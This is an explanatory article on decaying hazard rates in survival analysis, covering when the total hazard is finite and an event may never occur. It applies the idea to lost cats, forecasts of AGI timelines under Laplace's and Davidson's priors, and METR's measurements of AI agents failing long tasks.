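# Decaying hazard rates and when they imply an event may never occur

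## Hazard rates and the condition for an event to be certain

A hazard rate is the chance per unit of time that an event happens now, given that it has not happened yet. The idea comes from survival analysis, the branch of statistics that studies waiting times, such as how long patients live or how long people stay single or in a job. A hazard rate can rise with time, stay level or fall. If it falls, the event becomes less likely with each year that passes without it, which raises the question of whether it is certain to happen eventually.

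An event with a decaying hazard rate is still certain to happen eventually if the hazard rate, added up over all future time, has an infinite total. It may happen extremely late, however. If the total is finite, there is some chance that the event never happens.

### Survival, hazard and lost cats

Lost cats are a good first example. Huang, Coradini and colleagues (2018), in *Search Methods Used to Locate Missing Cats*, surveyed owners online and had usable times for 1,044 disappearances. Let the event be that the owner finds the cat alive. The estimated chance of this was 34% by day 7, 50% by day 30, 56% by day 61, 61% by one year and only 64% by four years.

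The *survival probability*, S(t), is the probability that the event has not happened by time t. The name comes from medicine, where the event is usually death. Here the event is the cat's return, so "survival" means that the cat is still not back. S is 66% after a week and 36% after four years.

The *hazard rate*, h(t), is the rate at which owners find cats alive, among those not yet found alive. It averaged about 6% a day in the first week and less than 0.01% a day between the first and the fourth year.

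The *cumulative hazard*, H(t), is the hazard rate integrated from the start to time t, or summed if time comes in steps. In *Survival Models*, Rodríguez suggests thinking of it as the sum of the risks a person faces from the start to t.

A falling hazard rate is easy to misread. Aalen and Gjessing (2001), in *Understanding the Shape of the Hazard Rate*, call the hazard rate an "elusive concept", partly because it mixes what happens to each individual with who is left in the group. The frailest patients die first, so a group's death rate can fall even while every patient in it is getting worse. Something similar probably happens with missing cats. Half of those found alive were within 50 metres of where they vanished, and a cat hiding under the porch is soon found, so the cats still missing a year later differ from those found early.

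### From the hazard rate to the probability of never

The survival probability follows from the hazard rate in a few steps. Over a short interval dt, the event happens if it has not happened before, which has probability S(t), and then happens now, which has probability h(t)dt. S falls by the product of the two:

dS/dt = −h(t) S(t)

Dividing both sides by S(t) turns the left side into the derivative of log S(t):

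d/dt log S(t) = −h(t)

Now integrate from 0 to t. At the start the event has not happened, so S(0) = 1 and log S(0) = 0. That leaves log S(t) = −H(t), or

S(t) = exp(−H(t))

Since h is never negative, H(t) never decreases. As t grows, H(t) either approaches a finite limit H(∞) or grows without bound. The *probability of never* is the limit of the survival probability, exp(−H(∞)), which is positive exactly when H(∞) is finite. So, as Rodríguez states, the cumulative hazard must diverge if the event is certain to occur.

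The cat figures look like this in these terms (the hazards come from the rounded percentages, so they are rough):

| Day | Not yet found alive, S | Cumulative hazard, H | Average hazard per day since the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 66% | 0.42 | 5.9% |
| 30 | 50% | 0.69 | 1.2% |
| 61 | 44% | 0.82 | 0.4% |
| 365 | 39% | 0.94 | 0.04% |
| 1,461 | 36% | 1.02 | 0.007% |

The total grew by only 0.08 in the last three years. Four years of data could not prove that it levels off, but it must, because cats eventually die. Seventeen of the owners had already found their cat dead.

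By the end of the table, the cumulative hazard H has passed 1, but more than a third of the cats are still missing. This is possible because H is not a probability. Hazard acts only on cases where the event has not yet happened, so a total of 1 leaves exp(−1), or 37%, of all cases without the event. A total of 3 leaves 5%, and a total of 0.1 leaves 90%. *A competing risks interpretation of Hawkes processes* (2020), a paper on processes in which one event can set off others, incorrectly puts the probability that an event never happens above 0.63 when the total hazard stays below 1. The correct lower bound is 0.37, and 0.63 is the upper bound on the probability that the event happens.

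### Distributions that add up to less than 100%

If there is a chance that an event never occurs, the probabilities of all the finite dates add up to less than 100%. Statisticians call such a distribution of arrival times *defective*, or improper. Vila, Nakano and Dorea (2026) point out in *Unified formulas for conditional quantities and transportation functionals* that it becomes an ordinary distribution if we add "infinity" to the list of possible dates and assign it the missing probability.

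Some common summary statistics don't exist when an event may never occur. In Rodríguez's example, the mean age at marriage can't be calculated for a whole population because some people never marry. The median still exists if at least half of the population marries, and the hazard rate and survival probability are still defined. One can instead study only the people who eventually marry. All of these quantities exist for that group, but its hazard rate is always higher than the whole population's, so the estimated time to marriage is earlier.

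Medical statisticians use defective distributions to account for patients whose disease never returns, and they call the probability that it never returns the *cure fraction*. *Competing-Risk Cure Models* (2026), a review of the field, explains that the cure fraction in these models comes solely from the level at which the survival curve flattens out, and that the models have no separate label for cured patients.

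One standard choice is the defective Gompertz distribution, in which the hazard rate starts at μ and shrinks exponentially as h(t) = μ exp(αt), with α negative. The total hazard is μ/|α|, so *A new approach for Bayesian joint modeling of longitudinal and cure-survival outcomes* (2025) gives the probability that the event never occurs as exp(μ/α). If the hazard starts at 0.1 a year and shrinks at a continuous rate of 10% a year, the total hazard is 1 and this probability is 36.8%.

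Aalen and Gjessing get a defective distribution in another way, by modeling the event as the moment when a randomly wandering quantity, such as the severity of an illness, first reaches a threshold. The quantity tends to drift in different directions in different individuals. In some, it drifts away from the threshold and may never reach it. The hazard rate for the group eventually falls in proportion to 1/t².

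Any defective survival curve can describe two kinds of population. In one, a fixed share was immune from the start and everyone else was certain to have the event eventually. In the other, everyone was at risk and the risk faded. S(t) is the same at every date in both cases, so the cause cannot be identified from the curve alone.

### The same test in yearly steps

Forecasts usually come in years, so the hazard rate becomes a *yearly chance*: p₁ in year 1, p₂ in year 2, and so on, each given that the event has not happened before. To get through N years without the event, the world has to get through each of them, so

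S(N) = (1 − p₁)(1 − p₂) … (1 − p_N)

*Is there a cap on longevity?* (Belzile, Davison and colleagues, 2021) connects the yearly chances p to the continuous formula by defining the cumulative hazard H as the sum of −log(1 − p). Then S = exp(−H) holds exactly. When p is small, −log(1 − p) is close to p, so the sum of the yearly chances approximates H.

The plain sum of the yearly chances is enough to determine whether the event is certain. If every yearly chance p is below 1, the infinite product of the (1 − p) is positive exactly when the sum of the p is finite. The proof takes two inequalities, and Balázs uses both in *A product-sum lemma*.

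Suppose first that the sum p₁ + p₂ + … is infinite. For every number x, 1 − x ≤ exp(−x). Applying this inequality to each of p₁, …, p_N and multiplying the results gives S(N) ≤ exp(−(p₁ + … + p_N)). The sum in the exponent grows without limit as N increases, so S(N) goes to zero and the event is certain.

Suppose the sum is finite. Then the yearly chances shrink towards zero, so from some year K onwards they are all below one half. For x between 0 and one half, 1 − x ≥ exp(−2x). The product from year K onwards is therefore at least exp(−2 × the sum from year K onwards), which is positive. The years before K contribute finitely many factors, each positive because each p is below 1. The whole product is therefore positive, so the event may never happen.

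The condition on p matters in that last step because a single year with a 100% chance makes the event certain, however small the rest of the sum is.

Changing the yearly chances for the first thousand years, or for any finite number of years, does not affect whether the sum over all years is finite or infinite. As long as the changed chances stay below 1, they can therefore alter the probability that the event never occurs, but not whether that probability is above zero.

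### Two forecasts that start at 10%

For example, two forecasts might both give an event a 10% chance in year 1. In the *harmonic* forecast, the chance in year n is 10%/n, so it is 5% in year 2, 3.3% in year 3, and 2.5% in year 4. In the *geometric* forecast, the chance falls by a tenth each year, to 9%, 8.1%, and then 7.3%.

The hazard rates in the harmonic forecast sum to 0.1 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + …). The series in parentheses has no finite total because it contains infinitely many groups of terms that each add up to more than a half: 1/3 + 1/4, the next four terms, the next eight, and so on. By the test, the event is certain.

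The yearly hazard rates in the geometric forecast sum to 0.1/(1 − 0.9) = 1. Because the sum is finite, the event may never happen. The first inequality in the proof gives an upper bound of exp(−1), or 36.8%, on the probability that it never happens. Multiplying together one minus each year's hazard rate gives the actual probability, 35.8%.

| Year | Yearly chance, harmonic | Yearly chance, geometric | No event yet, harmonic | No event yet, geometric |
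|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 5% | 9% | 85.5% | 81.9% |
| 10 | 1% | 3.9% | 74.0% | 50.9% |
| 34 | 0.294% | 0.309% | 65.7% | 36.8% |
| 35 | 0.286% | 0.278% | 65.5% | 36.7% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 0.0003% | 59.0% | 35.8% |
| 1,000 | 0.01% | practically 0 | 46.9% | 35.8% |
| 100,000 | 0.0001% | practically 0 | 29.6% | 35.8% |

The harmonic forecast has the lower yearly chance from year 2 to year 34, yet it is the one in which the event is certain. An early decline in the yearly chance, even a steep one, does not show whether the event is certain to occur.

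Although the event is certain under the harmonic forecast, it can take a very long time to happen. The harmonic survival probability after N years is close to 0.936 divided by the tenth root of N, so it falls by only about a fifth when N increases tenfold. It drops below one half in year 527 and takes about five billion years to fall to 10%. The geometric survival probability drops below one half in year 11. Among only the cases in which the event does happen under the geometric forecast, half have happened by year 5. Over a century, the geometric forecast gives the event a 64% chance, compared with 41% for the harmonic forecast. The harmonic probability of the event does not overtake the geometric one until around year 15,000.

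In the harmonic forecast, the probability that the event never happens stays at zero however many years pass without it. In the geometric forecast, that probability starts at 36% and rises to 70% after 10 years without the event and 97% after 34, because the total remaining hazard shrinks.

### Artificial general intelligence as the event

What follows applies the test mainly to forecasts of artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do virtually any cognitive task as well as a human. *Semi-Informative Priors Over AI Timelines*, Davidson's report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, also requires that the AI cost no more than the human would. In the simplest version of Davidson's model, each calendar year since 1956 counts as a *trial*, or one opportunity for AGI to arrive, and the yearly chance falls with each failed trial.

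Other forecasters use the term "AGI" differently. Demis Hassabis, the founder of Google DeepMind, uses it to mean human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities and expects it within two to three years, according to Kanchwala (2026) in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, said in September 2026 that AGI was already here. Neither defined the term, as AGI Society notes in *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026). A hazard rate is the chance of an event that has not happened yet, so it no longer applies to AGI as Huang and Brockman use the term.

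People interpret a falling yearly chance of AGI in three ways: AGI will come later but is still certain, there was always some chance that it would never come, or the chance falls because effort stops growing. People with different interpretations can agree on the chance for next year but disagree about whether the yearly chances add up to a finite total.

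## Which rates of decline leave a chance of never

The total hazard is finite only if the hazard rate falls fast enough, and the dividing line is close to 1/t. The harmonic forecast, which falls like 1/t, makes the event certain, but a hazard rate that falls like 1/t² leaves a chance that it never happens.

### Common rates of decline

The table is ordered from no decline to the fastest decline. The constants b and c are positive, and ln is the natural logarithm.

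| Hazard rate h(t) | Cumulative hazard H(t) | Survival probability S(t) | Probability of never | Median finite? | Mean finite? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| c | ct | exp(−ct) | 0 | yes | yes |
| c/t^a, a between 0 and 1 | c(t^(1−a) − 1)/(1 − a) | exp(−H), which falls faster than any power of t | 0 | yes | yes |
| c/t | c ln t | t^(−c) | 0 | yes | only if c > 1 |
| c/(t ln t) | c ln ln t | (ln t)^(−c) | 0 | yes | no |
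| c/(t ln² t) | c(1 − 1/ln t) | levels off | exp(−c) | only if c > 0.69 | no |
| c/t^a, a above 1 | c(1 − t^(1−a))/(a − 1) | levels off | exp(−c/(a − 1)) | only if c/(a − 1) > 0.69 | no |
| c exp(−bt) | (c/b)(1 − exp(−bt)) | levels off | exp(−c/b) | only if c/b > 0.69 | no |

Some of these hazard rates are infinite at t = 0, so their rows have to start later. The powers of t start at t = 1, and the two rows with logarithms start at t = e, about 2.7. The other two rows start at t = 0.

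The same classification works for yearly chances. For a positive, steadily falling function, the difference between the sum over whole years and the integral approaches a limit, a theorem that Hardy (1910), in *Orders of Infinity*, credits to Maclaurin and Cauchy. The sum and the integral are therefore either both finite or both infinite.

The 0.69 in the median column is ln 2. Survival drops to one half when the cumulative hazard reaches ln 2, so if the cumulative hazard levels off below that value, the event happens in fewer than half of all cases.

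The mean time to the event is the area under the survival curve, as Rodríguez shows by integrating by parts. If the curve levels off above zero, that area is infinite. But an infinite mean doesn't imply a chance of never. With h(t) = 0.1/t, the event is certain and the median is finite, but the curve falls so slowly that the area under it is infinite.

### How sharp the border is

The hazard rate h(t) = 0.1/(1 + t)^a, with t in years from now, starts at 10% a year for any a. Integrating it over all future time gives a total hazard of 0.1/(a − 1) if a is above 1 and infinity if a is exactly 1.

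| a | Total hazard | No event after 100 years | Probability of never |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.1 | 90.6% | 90.5% |
| 1.5 | 0.2 | 83.5% | 82% |
| 1.1 | 1 | 69.1% | 37% |
| 1.01 | 10 | 63.7% | 0.005% |
| 1 | infinite | 63.0% | 0 |

The chances of getting through the first century without the event differ by only six percentage points between a = 1.1 and a = 1, but the probability that the event never occurs is 37% for a = 1.1 and zero for a = 1. Knowing only that the hazard rate falls "roughly like 1/t" is therefore not enough to tell whether the event is certain to happen eventually.

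When a = 1.01, the total hazard is 10, so the survival probability eventually falls to about 0.005%, but half of that hazard comes after year 2^100, or about 10^30. When a = 1, the survival probability takes about 3 × 10^43 years to fall to the same level. The two forecasts are the same for any practical purpose, although only the first leaves a chance that the event never occurs.

The constant c affects the probability that the event never occurs only when a is greater than 1. At a = 1, the event is certain to occur eventually whether c is 10 or 0.001. At a = 1.1, the probability that it never occurs is exp(−10c), so cutting c from 0.1 to 0.01 raises that probability from 37% to 90%.

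### The cases between 1/t and 1/t^1.01

The function 1/(t ln t) eventually falls faster than 1/t but more slowly than 1/t^a for any a above 1, because ln t grows more slowly than any positive power of t.

To find its total, measure time by u = ln t. This clock advances by one unit each time t is multiplied by e. Since du = dt/t,

∫ dt/(t ln t) = ∫ du/u = ln u = ln ln t

which grows without limit. For the next row of the table, the same change of clock gives

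∫ dt/(t ln² t) = ∫ du/u²

which is finite. So the contest between 1/t and 1/t² repeats itself on the logarithmic clock. An extra factor of ln t makes the difference, and that factor is only 6.9 at t = 1,000 and 13.8 at t = 1,000,000.

Adding up terms would not reveal that the sum of 1/(n ln n) is infinite and the sum of 1/(n ln² n) is finite. Hardy printed a table of such sums that J. Jackson had calculated. Starting at n = 2, the first sum passes 3 after 8,690 terms and 5 after 1.3 × 10^29. The second totals about 2.11, but getting two decimal places right takes 7.23 × 10^86 terms.

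Scientific American's *The Scenic Route to Infinity* compares the first of these with the harmonic series, 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 and so on, which reaches about 230 after a googol (10^100) terms. It gives the sum of 1/(n ln n) at that point as about 5.4, which is the value of ln ln of a googol. The sum is nearer 6.2, because its first few terms are larger than the matching pieces of the integral.

In such cases, an event that is certain to happen eventually can still take extremely long. With h(t) = 0.1/(t ln t), the survival probability is (ln t)^(−0.1). It falls to one half when ln t = 2^10 = 1,024, so t = e^1024, a 445-digit number of years. At the present age of the universe, about 14 billion years, the probability that the event has not happened is still 73%. The survival probability halves again when ln t reaches 2^20, or about a million.

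### Why there is no slowest decline that leaves a chance of never

Changing the time scale again, to ln ln t, gives another pair of hazard rates. The rate 1/(t ln t ln ln t) has an infinite total, and 1/(t ln t (ln ln t)²) has a finite one. We can keep adding logarithms forever, and each new pair lies between the two rates in the previous pair.

There is no slowest decline that still leaves a chance of never, whether or not the rate involves logarithms. Ash and Plaza (2020) prove the equivalent result for sums in a few lines and a picture, in *No existe una serie convergente que sea la mayor* ("There is no largest convergent series"). The argument for hazard rates is as follows.

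Take any hazard rate h(t) with a finite total, and let R(t) be the hazard still to come after time t. R(t) shrinks to zero as t grows. Now define a new hazard rate, h(t)/√R(t). Its ratio to the old one is 1/√R(t), which grows without limit, so the new hazard rate falls more slowly. To find its total, note that R falls at the rate h, so h = −dR/dt and

∫ h/√R dt = 2√R(0)

This is finite, so the new hazard rate also leaves a chance of never, namely exp(−2√R(0)). If the old total was 1, the probability of never drops from 37% to 14%. The same recipe turns any hazard rate that leaves a chance of never into one that declines more slowly and still leaves a chance, so there is no slowest such rate.

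Applying the recipe to c/(t ln² t) gives a hazard rate proportional to 1/(t (ln t)^1.5). Repeating it lowers the exponent of ln t to 1.25, then 1.125, and so on, approaching 1 but never reaching it. The hazard rate 1/(t ln t (ln ln t)²) eventually falls more slowly than every member of this sequence, yet it also leaves a chance that the event never occurs.

There is also no fastest decline that still makes an event certain. Dividing a hazard rate h that has an infinite total by its cumulative hazard H gives a new rate, h/H. Its integral, ln H, grows more slowly than H but still without limit. Starting with a constant hazard rate of 1, for which H is t, repeated division gives 1/t, then 1/(t ln t), then 1/(t ln t ln ln t).

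The Abel–Dini theorem, which Gnanapragasam (2019) proves for sums in *Infinite Series*, applies to series whose total is infinite. If each term is divided by the running total raised to some power, the new total is infinite when the power is 1 or less and finite when it is above 1. Gnanapragasam uses the theorem to show that no single series can be the standard of comparison for all others. This means that no curve can be drawn with every hazard rate below it leaving a chance that the event never happens and every hazard rate above it leaving none.

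If the yearly chance falls steadily and the event may never happen, the yearly chance multiplied by the number of the year must tend to zero (Hardy's condition). So the event is certain if the yearly chance falls steadily but always stays above, say, 1%/n in year n. But a product that tends to zero does not show that the event may never happen. With a yearly chance of 10%/(n ln n), counting from year 2, the product is 10%/ln n, which tends to zero, yet the event is still certain.

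### The chance of never after a period without the event

Suppose that time t has come and the event hasn't happened. The probability that it never will is the probability of never divided by the probability of getting this far:

P(never, given no event by t) = S(∞)/S(t) = exp(−H(∞))/exp(−H(t)) = exp(−∫ h from t onward)

If the event has not occurred yet, the probability that it never will depends only on the total hazard still to come. In every defective distribution, that remaining hazard shrinks towards zero over time, so the probability rises towards 100%, as it did in the geometric forecast. The speed of this rise varies greatly between distributions.

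The exponentially shrinking hazard rate 0.1 exp(−0.1t) starts at 10% a year and has a total of 1, as does the case a = 1.1 from above.

| Years without the event | Probability of never, exponential decline | Probability of never, a = 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 36.8% | 36.8% |
| 10 | 69.2% | 45.5% |
| 100 | 99.995% | 53.2% |
| 1,000 | practically 100% | 60.6% |
| 1,000,000 | practically 100% | 77.8% |

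The forecaster set the hazard rates in both columns at the start and has not revised them. The only new information is that the event has not happened yet.

In a footnote to *The Lindy Effect*, Ord (2023) notes that a standard definition of the hazard rate requires the cumulative hazard to grow without bound, which rules out a rate that falls as fast as 1/t². He then drops this requirement and observes that an object's chance of lasting forever grows with its age. This generalises the Lindy effect, in which the longer something has lasted, the longer it is expected to continue.

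The footnote adds that the mean and the median both become infinite. The mean is infinite from the start, but the median may become infinite only later. For a = 1.1, the median starts at about 135,000 years and becomes infinite after 38 years without the event, when the probability that the event never occurs passes one half.

### Hazard rates that tend to zero, and hazard rates that jump about

A yearly hazard rate that tends to zero leaves a chance that the event never happens only if the rate falls fast enough. A rate of 0.1/√t falls too slowly, and the probability that the event has happened by t = 256 is already 95%.

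If a hazard rate falls steadily, it must tend to zero to leave a chance that the event never happens. Even a tiny permanent floor makes the event certain to happen eventually. If we add a constant 0.01% a year to the exponential decline from the last table, the survival curve looks almost flat for centuries at about 37%. But it halves roughly every 7,000 years, so it tends to zero.

The hazard rate doesn't have to fall steadily for there to be a chance that an event never happens. For example, governments might be able to sign a treaty only at conferences held in years 1, 4, 9, 16 and so on, with a chance of 10%/n at a conference in year n. The yearly chance is then zero in most years and jumps at each conference. The chances at the conferences are 10%, 2.5%, 1.1%, 0.6% and so on. They total about 0.16, and the probability that nobody ever signs is 84%. If there were a conference every year,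 the same formula would make it certain that the treaty is eventually signed.

This example also fails Hardy's check, because the chance multiplied by the year is 10% at every conference. The check applies only to chances that fall steadily.

In continuous time, an event may never occur even if its hazard rate doesn't tend to zero. Suppose a rocket can launch only during one window a year, and the hazard rate is 0.1 a day whenever the window is open. The window lasts a day in the first year and half as long each year after that. The hazard rate returns to the same peak every year, but its total over all years is only 0.2, so there is an 82% chance that the rocket never launches.

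### A measured case: AI agents and long tasks

Researchers have measured a declining hazard rate for AI agents, AI systems that carry out tasks on their own. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, gives agents software tasks and records how often they succeed. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* measures task length by how long a human expert takes. An agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it is predicted to succeed half the time.

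The current set has 228 tasks, according to Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. Software engineers typically made about four timed attempts at each one, but for 29% of the tasks METR had no usable timings and relied on an expert's figure. GPT-4 has a time horizon of about 4 minutes.

We can treat these data as survival data, with the agent's failure as the event and minutes of human working time as the time scale. An agent survives a task by completing it. A positive probability of never failing would mean that the agent keeps at least some fixed, nonzero chance of success however long the task is.

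Ord at first suggested that the hazard rate was constant. In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave that up because of an analysis by Gus Hamilton. Hamilton had fitted a Weibull curve, a standard choice in survival analysis with one more parameter than the constant-hazard model:

S(t) = exp(−(t/s)^k)

The parameter s sets the time scale. The hazard rate is constant if k is 1 and falls if k is below 1. Hamilton estimated k to be below 1 for every AI model, mostly around 0.6, and about 0.37 for humans. The difference from 1 was statistically significant every time, which convinced Ord.

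The cumulative hazard of this curve is (t/s)^k, and the hazard rate is proportional to t^(k−1). The rate falls like 1/t^0.4 for the agents and 1/t^0.63 for humans. Both belong in the second row of the first table, where the cumulative hazard is infinite, so the fitted curve implies that the agents are certain to fail if the task is long enough.

Hamilton's choice of curve guaranteed this result, since (t/s)^k grows without limit for every positive k. METR's own curve has the same property. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, writes it as

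S(t) = 1/(1 + (t/m)^β)

where m is the 50% time horizon and β sets the steepness. Its cumulative hazard is ln(1 + (t/m)^β), which also diverges. On long tasks its hazard rate is close to β/t, right on the border. To find a chance of never in these data, someone would have to fit a curve that is allowed to level off above zero.

Ord reports that METR's curve fits slightly better than the Weibull curve but that the two differ greatly at the extremes. The task length at which an agent succeeds 99% of the time is 20 times shorter on the Weibull curve. For tasks 100 times as long as the 50% time horizon, a Weibull curve with k = 0.6 gives a success rate of 0.002%, while METR's curve gives 2.5% if β is 0.8, a value that Zhao uses for illustration.

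The claim in Ord's title, that the hazard rate falls *during* a task, is doubtful. METR's data compare different tasks, each at a single length, and Zhao shows that this leaves the question open. If every task had a constant hazard rate but some tasks were harder than others, the combined curve would still show a decline, for much the same reason that the chance of finding a missing cat falls once the easily found cats are gone. When Zhao simulated data with a constant hazard rate within each task, the Weibull fit gave k = 0.53.

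Zhao gets around the problem by looking at repeated runs of the same task. If the hazard rate within a task is constant, two successes on a 30-minute task are as likely as one success on a 60-minute task. If the rate falls during the task, the second half hour is safer than the first, so one success on the longer task is more likely than two on the shorter one. Zhao made hundreds of such estimates from METR's public data, and none of the 95% intervals clearly indicated a falling hazard rate.

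For the five strongest models in METR's older data set, runs from separate batches suggested instead that the hazard rate does not simply fall. Results from the newer data set are mixed and depend on where the human times came from. Zhao's test also assumes that the spread of difficulty is the same at every task length and that a long task behaves like a short one continued. These data can't confirm either assumption. A safer conclusion is that, as tasks get longer, success falls more slowly than a single constant hazard rate would predict.

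The decline is also uneven. METR's curve assumes that difficulty for AI rises linearly with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian let the data determine the shape and found that difficulty barely rises between 2 and 30 minutes, then climbs again. The hazard rate drops almost to zero over that range and then rises again. Someone who had seen only tasks of up to half an hour might have thought that the success rate had levelled off for good.

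## The view that failure means later, not never

A gambler plays a slot machine without knowing how often it pays out. After a hundred losses in a row, the gambler will think a win on the next pull less likely than at the start. The machine hasn't changed, but the gambler has learned that wins are rare. If it pays out once in 1,000 pulls on average, the chance of at least one win in 10,000 pulls is still 99.995%, and that chance approaches 100% as the number of pulls grows.

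The falling yearly chance of AGI may work the same way. Decades of failure are evidence that AGI is hard to build, so the estimated chance for next year should be lower than the yearly chance people assumed in 1956. But if each year has some fixed chance of success, however small, and research never stops, AGI is certain to arrive eventually. On this view, each failure only makes the expected date later.

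### Laplace's rule of succession

Let p be the chance of success on each trial, the same every time but unknown. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all values of p between 0 and 1 as equally likely at the start. For a given p, the chance of n failures in a row is (1 − p)^n. Averaging this over all values of p gives the survival probability:

S(n) = ∫₀¹ (1 − p)^n dp = 1/(n + 1)

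The chance that the next trial succeeds after n failures is the fraction of S that this trial removes:

1 − S(n + 1)/S(n) = 1 − (n + 1)/(n + 2) = 1/(n + 2)

Under the *rule of succession*, an event that has never happened has a chance of 1/2 on the first trial, 1/3 after one failure, 1/4 after two, and so on. These chances form the harmonic series without its first term, so their sum is infinite and the event is certain to happen eventually.

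Laplace's best-known example of the rule of succession was the sunrise. Zabell (1989) recounts in *The Rule of Succession* that Laplace took history to be 5,000 years long, or 1,826,213 days, and offered odds of 1,826,214 to one that the sun would rise the next day. But after n identical outcomes, the rule gives a probability of (n + 1)/(N + 1) that the run continues through trial N, which tends to zero as N grows. The rule therefore makes it certain that the sun will eventually fail to rise, just as it makes AGI certain eventually, however many attempts have failed.

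The philosopher C. D. Broad found the same formula in 1918 for draws from an urn containing a finite number of balls. Zabell reports that people at the time saw it as a serious setback for attempts to justify induction by probability. Even if we have seen many black ravens, and no others, it is unlikely under this formula that all ravens are black unless we have already seen a large share of all ravens.

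The finite version also shows that the certainty of eventual success depends on the trials never ending. If 64 trials have failed and there will only be 1,000, the chance that all 1,000 fail is 65/1,001, or about 6.5%.

### Only a chance of exactly zero leaves a chance of never

The event is also certain under priors other than Laplace's. Let p have any prior distribution, and let P denote probabilities under it. The survival probability S(n) is then the average of (1 − p)^n over the prior.

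If p is exactly zero, every trial fails, so S(n) can never drop below P(p = 0). For an upper limit, pick any small positive number ε. If p is at most ε, the chance of n failures is at most 1. If p is above ε, it is at most (1 − ε)^n. Together,

P(p = 0) ≤ S(n) ≤ P(p ≤ ε) + (1 − ε)^n

The last term vanishes as n grows, so the probability of never lies between P(p = 0) and P(p ≤ ε). This holds for every ε, and P(p ≤ ε) shrinks to P(p = 0) as ε shrinks to zero. Therefore

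S(∞) = P(p = 0)

The probability that the event never happens equals the prior probability that p, the chance per trial, is exactly zero. A continuous prior gives every single value of p, including zero, a probability of zero, so it rules out never. Even a pessimistic forecaster who is sure that p is below one in a trillion, but spreads probability continuously over the values below that, must conclude that the event is certain to happen eventually. The yearly chances such a prior produces always have an infinite sum, so they can't eventually decline like 1/n².

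They can come close to the border, however. Consider a prior with density 1/(p ln²(1/p)) for p between 0 and 1/e, or about 0.37. The density shoots up to infinity near zero. The probability that p is below x is

P(p < x) = ∫₀ˣ dp/(p ln²(1/p)) = 1/ln(1/x)

This equals 1 at x = 1/e, as it should. It gives a probability of 7.2% to values of p below one in a million and 0.4% to values below one in a googol.

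A run of n failures is strong evidence against values of p well above 1/n and hardly any evidence against values well below it. S(n) is therefore close to P(p < 1/n), which is 1/ln n. The chance of no success is still about 7% after a million trials and 3.6% after a trillion, compared with one in a million and one in a trillion under Laplace's rule. It falls to 1% after about 10^43 trials. After n failures, the chance of success on the next trial is close to 1/(n ln n), which falls faster than 1/n but still has an infinite sum. A density proportional to 1/p² or even 1/p would put more weight on tiny values, but its integral near zero is infinite, so it isn't a probability distribution.

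### Davidson's semi-informative priors

Laplace's rule gives absurdly high probabilities of AGI for the early years of AI research. With one trial a year from 1956, it gives a 50% chance in the first year and 91% within the first ten. Davidson kept the rule's structure but replaced its starting point with judgements about how hard such projects usually are. The result is a *semi-informative prior* with four inputs.

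| Input | What it sets | Laplace's rule | Davidson's central case for yearly trials |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start date | When failures begin to count | 1956 | 1956 |
| Trial definition | What counts as one opportunity | A calendar year | A calendar year |
| First-trial probability (ftp) | The chance of success before any failure | 1/2 | 1/300 |
| Virtual successes (v) | How slowly the chance falls | 1 | 1 |

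The year 1956 is the date of the Dartmouth workshop, the usual birth date of AI as a field. The name "virtual successes" comes from imagining that some trials took place before the first real one. Let v be the number of imagined successes and f the number of imagined failures. The prior for p is then a beta distribution, with density proportional to

p^(v−1) (1 − p)^(f−1)

Its mean is v/(v + f), which is the first-trial probability. By Bayes' rule, each observed failure multiplies the density by 1 − p. That raises the exponent of 1 − p by one, exactly as if f had been one higher. After n failures the mean is therefore v/(v + f + n). Dividing the top and bottom by v, and using (v + f)/v = 1/ftp, gives

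yearly chance after n failures = 1/(1/ftp + n/v)

With a first-trial probability of 1/2 and one virtual success, this is 1/(2 + n), Laplace's rule.

By the end of 2020, 64 trials had failed. In the central case the chance for the next year was 1/(300 + 64), or 1/364. The chance of getting from there to the end of 2036 without AGI is

363/364 × 364/365 × … × 378/379 = 363/379 = 95.8%

so the chance of AGI by 2036 is 4.2%. Laplace's rule gives 65/81 for the same sixteen failures, and a 20% chance of AGI. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022), a visual guide to the framework, mistakenly gives 4% as the first-trial probability. The input is 1/300, or 0.33%, and the 4% is what comes out for 2036.

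If we extend the calculation beyond 2036, the chance that there is still no AGI, given none by 2020, is:

| Yearly trials since 1956 | Laplace's rule | ftp 1/300, v = 1 | ftp 1/300, v = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 (end of 2036) | 80% | 95.8% | 96.4% |
| 144 (end of 2100) | 45% | 82% | 85% |
| 1,000 | 6.5% | 28% | 43% |
| 10,000 | 0.65% | 3.5% | 14% |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0065% | 0.036% | 1.5% |

All three columns go to zero, as they must with a continuous prior. After a large number n of failures, the yearly chance of success is close to v/n, where v is the number of virtual successes. This chance declines like the harmonic forecast, and the probability of having had no success falls like n^(−v). If v is 1 or less, the mean waiting time is infinite even though AGI is certain to arrive eventually. In the central case, the median waiting time from 1956 is 299 years.

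According to Davidson, these priors all imply that AGI "will happen eventually" if the inputs to AI research keep growing without limit, though perhaps only after a very long time. Trials can represent calendar time, which grows whatever people do, or increases in research effort or computing power, which may stop.

A reader could easily miss the assumption behind this. Hanson (2020), in *Review of “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”*, contrasts ideal mathematical papers, which make their assumptions clear at the start, with papers that scatter them throughout. Here the certainty comes from choosing a beta distribution, which is continuous, but the remark about AGI happening eventually appears only in a late section on extending the model.

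### Where the inputs come from

The first-trial probability matters most. Raising it from 1/1,000 to 1/100 increases the chance of AGI by 2036 from 1.5% to 8.9%. Davidson compared AGI with several kinds of project to find a reasonable value. In a list of 11 ambitious goals achieved by scientific and technical fields, the median time taken was 75 years. Allowing for the failures that such a list leaves out, Davidson conservatively guessed a 25% chance of AGI within a century of effort, which corresponds to a first-trial probability of 1/300.

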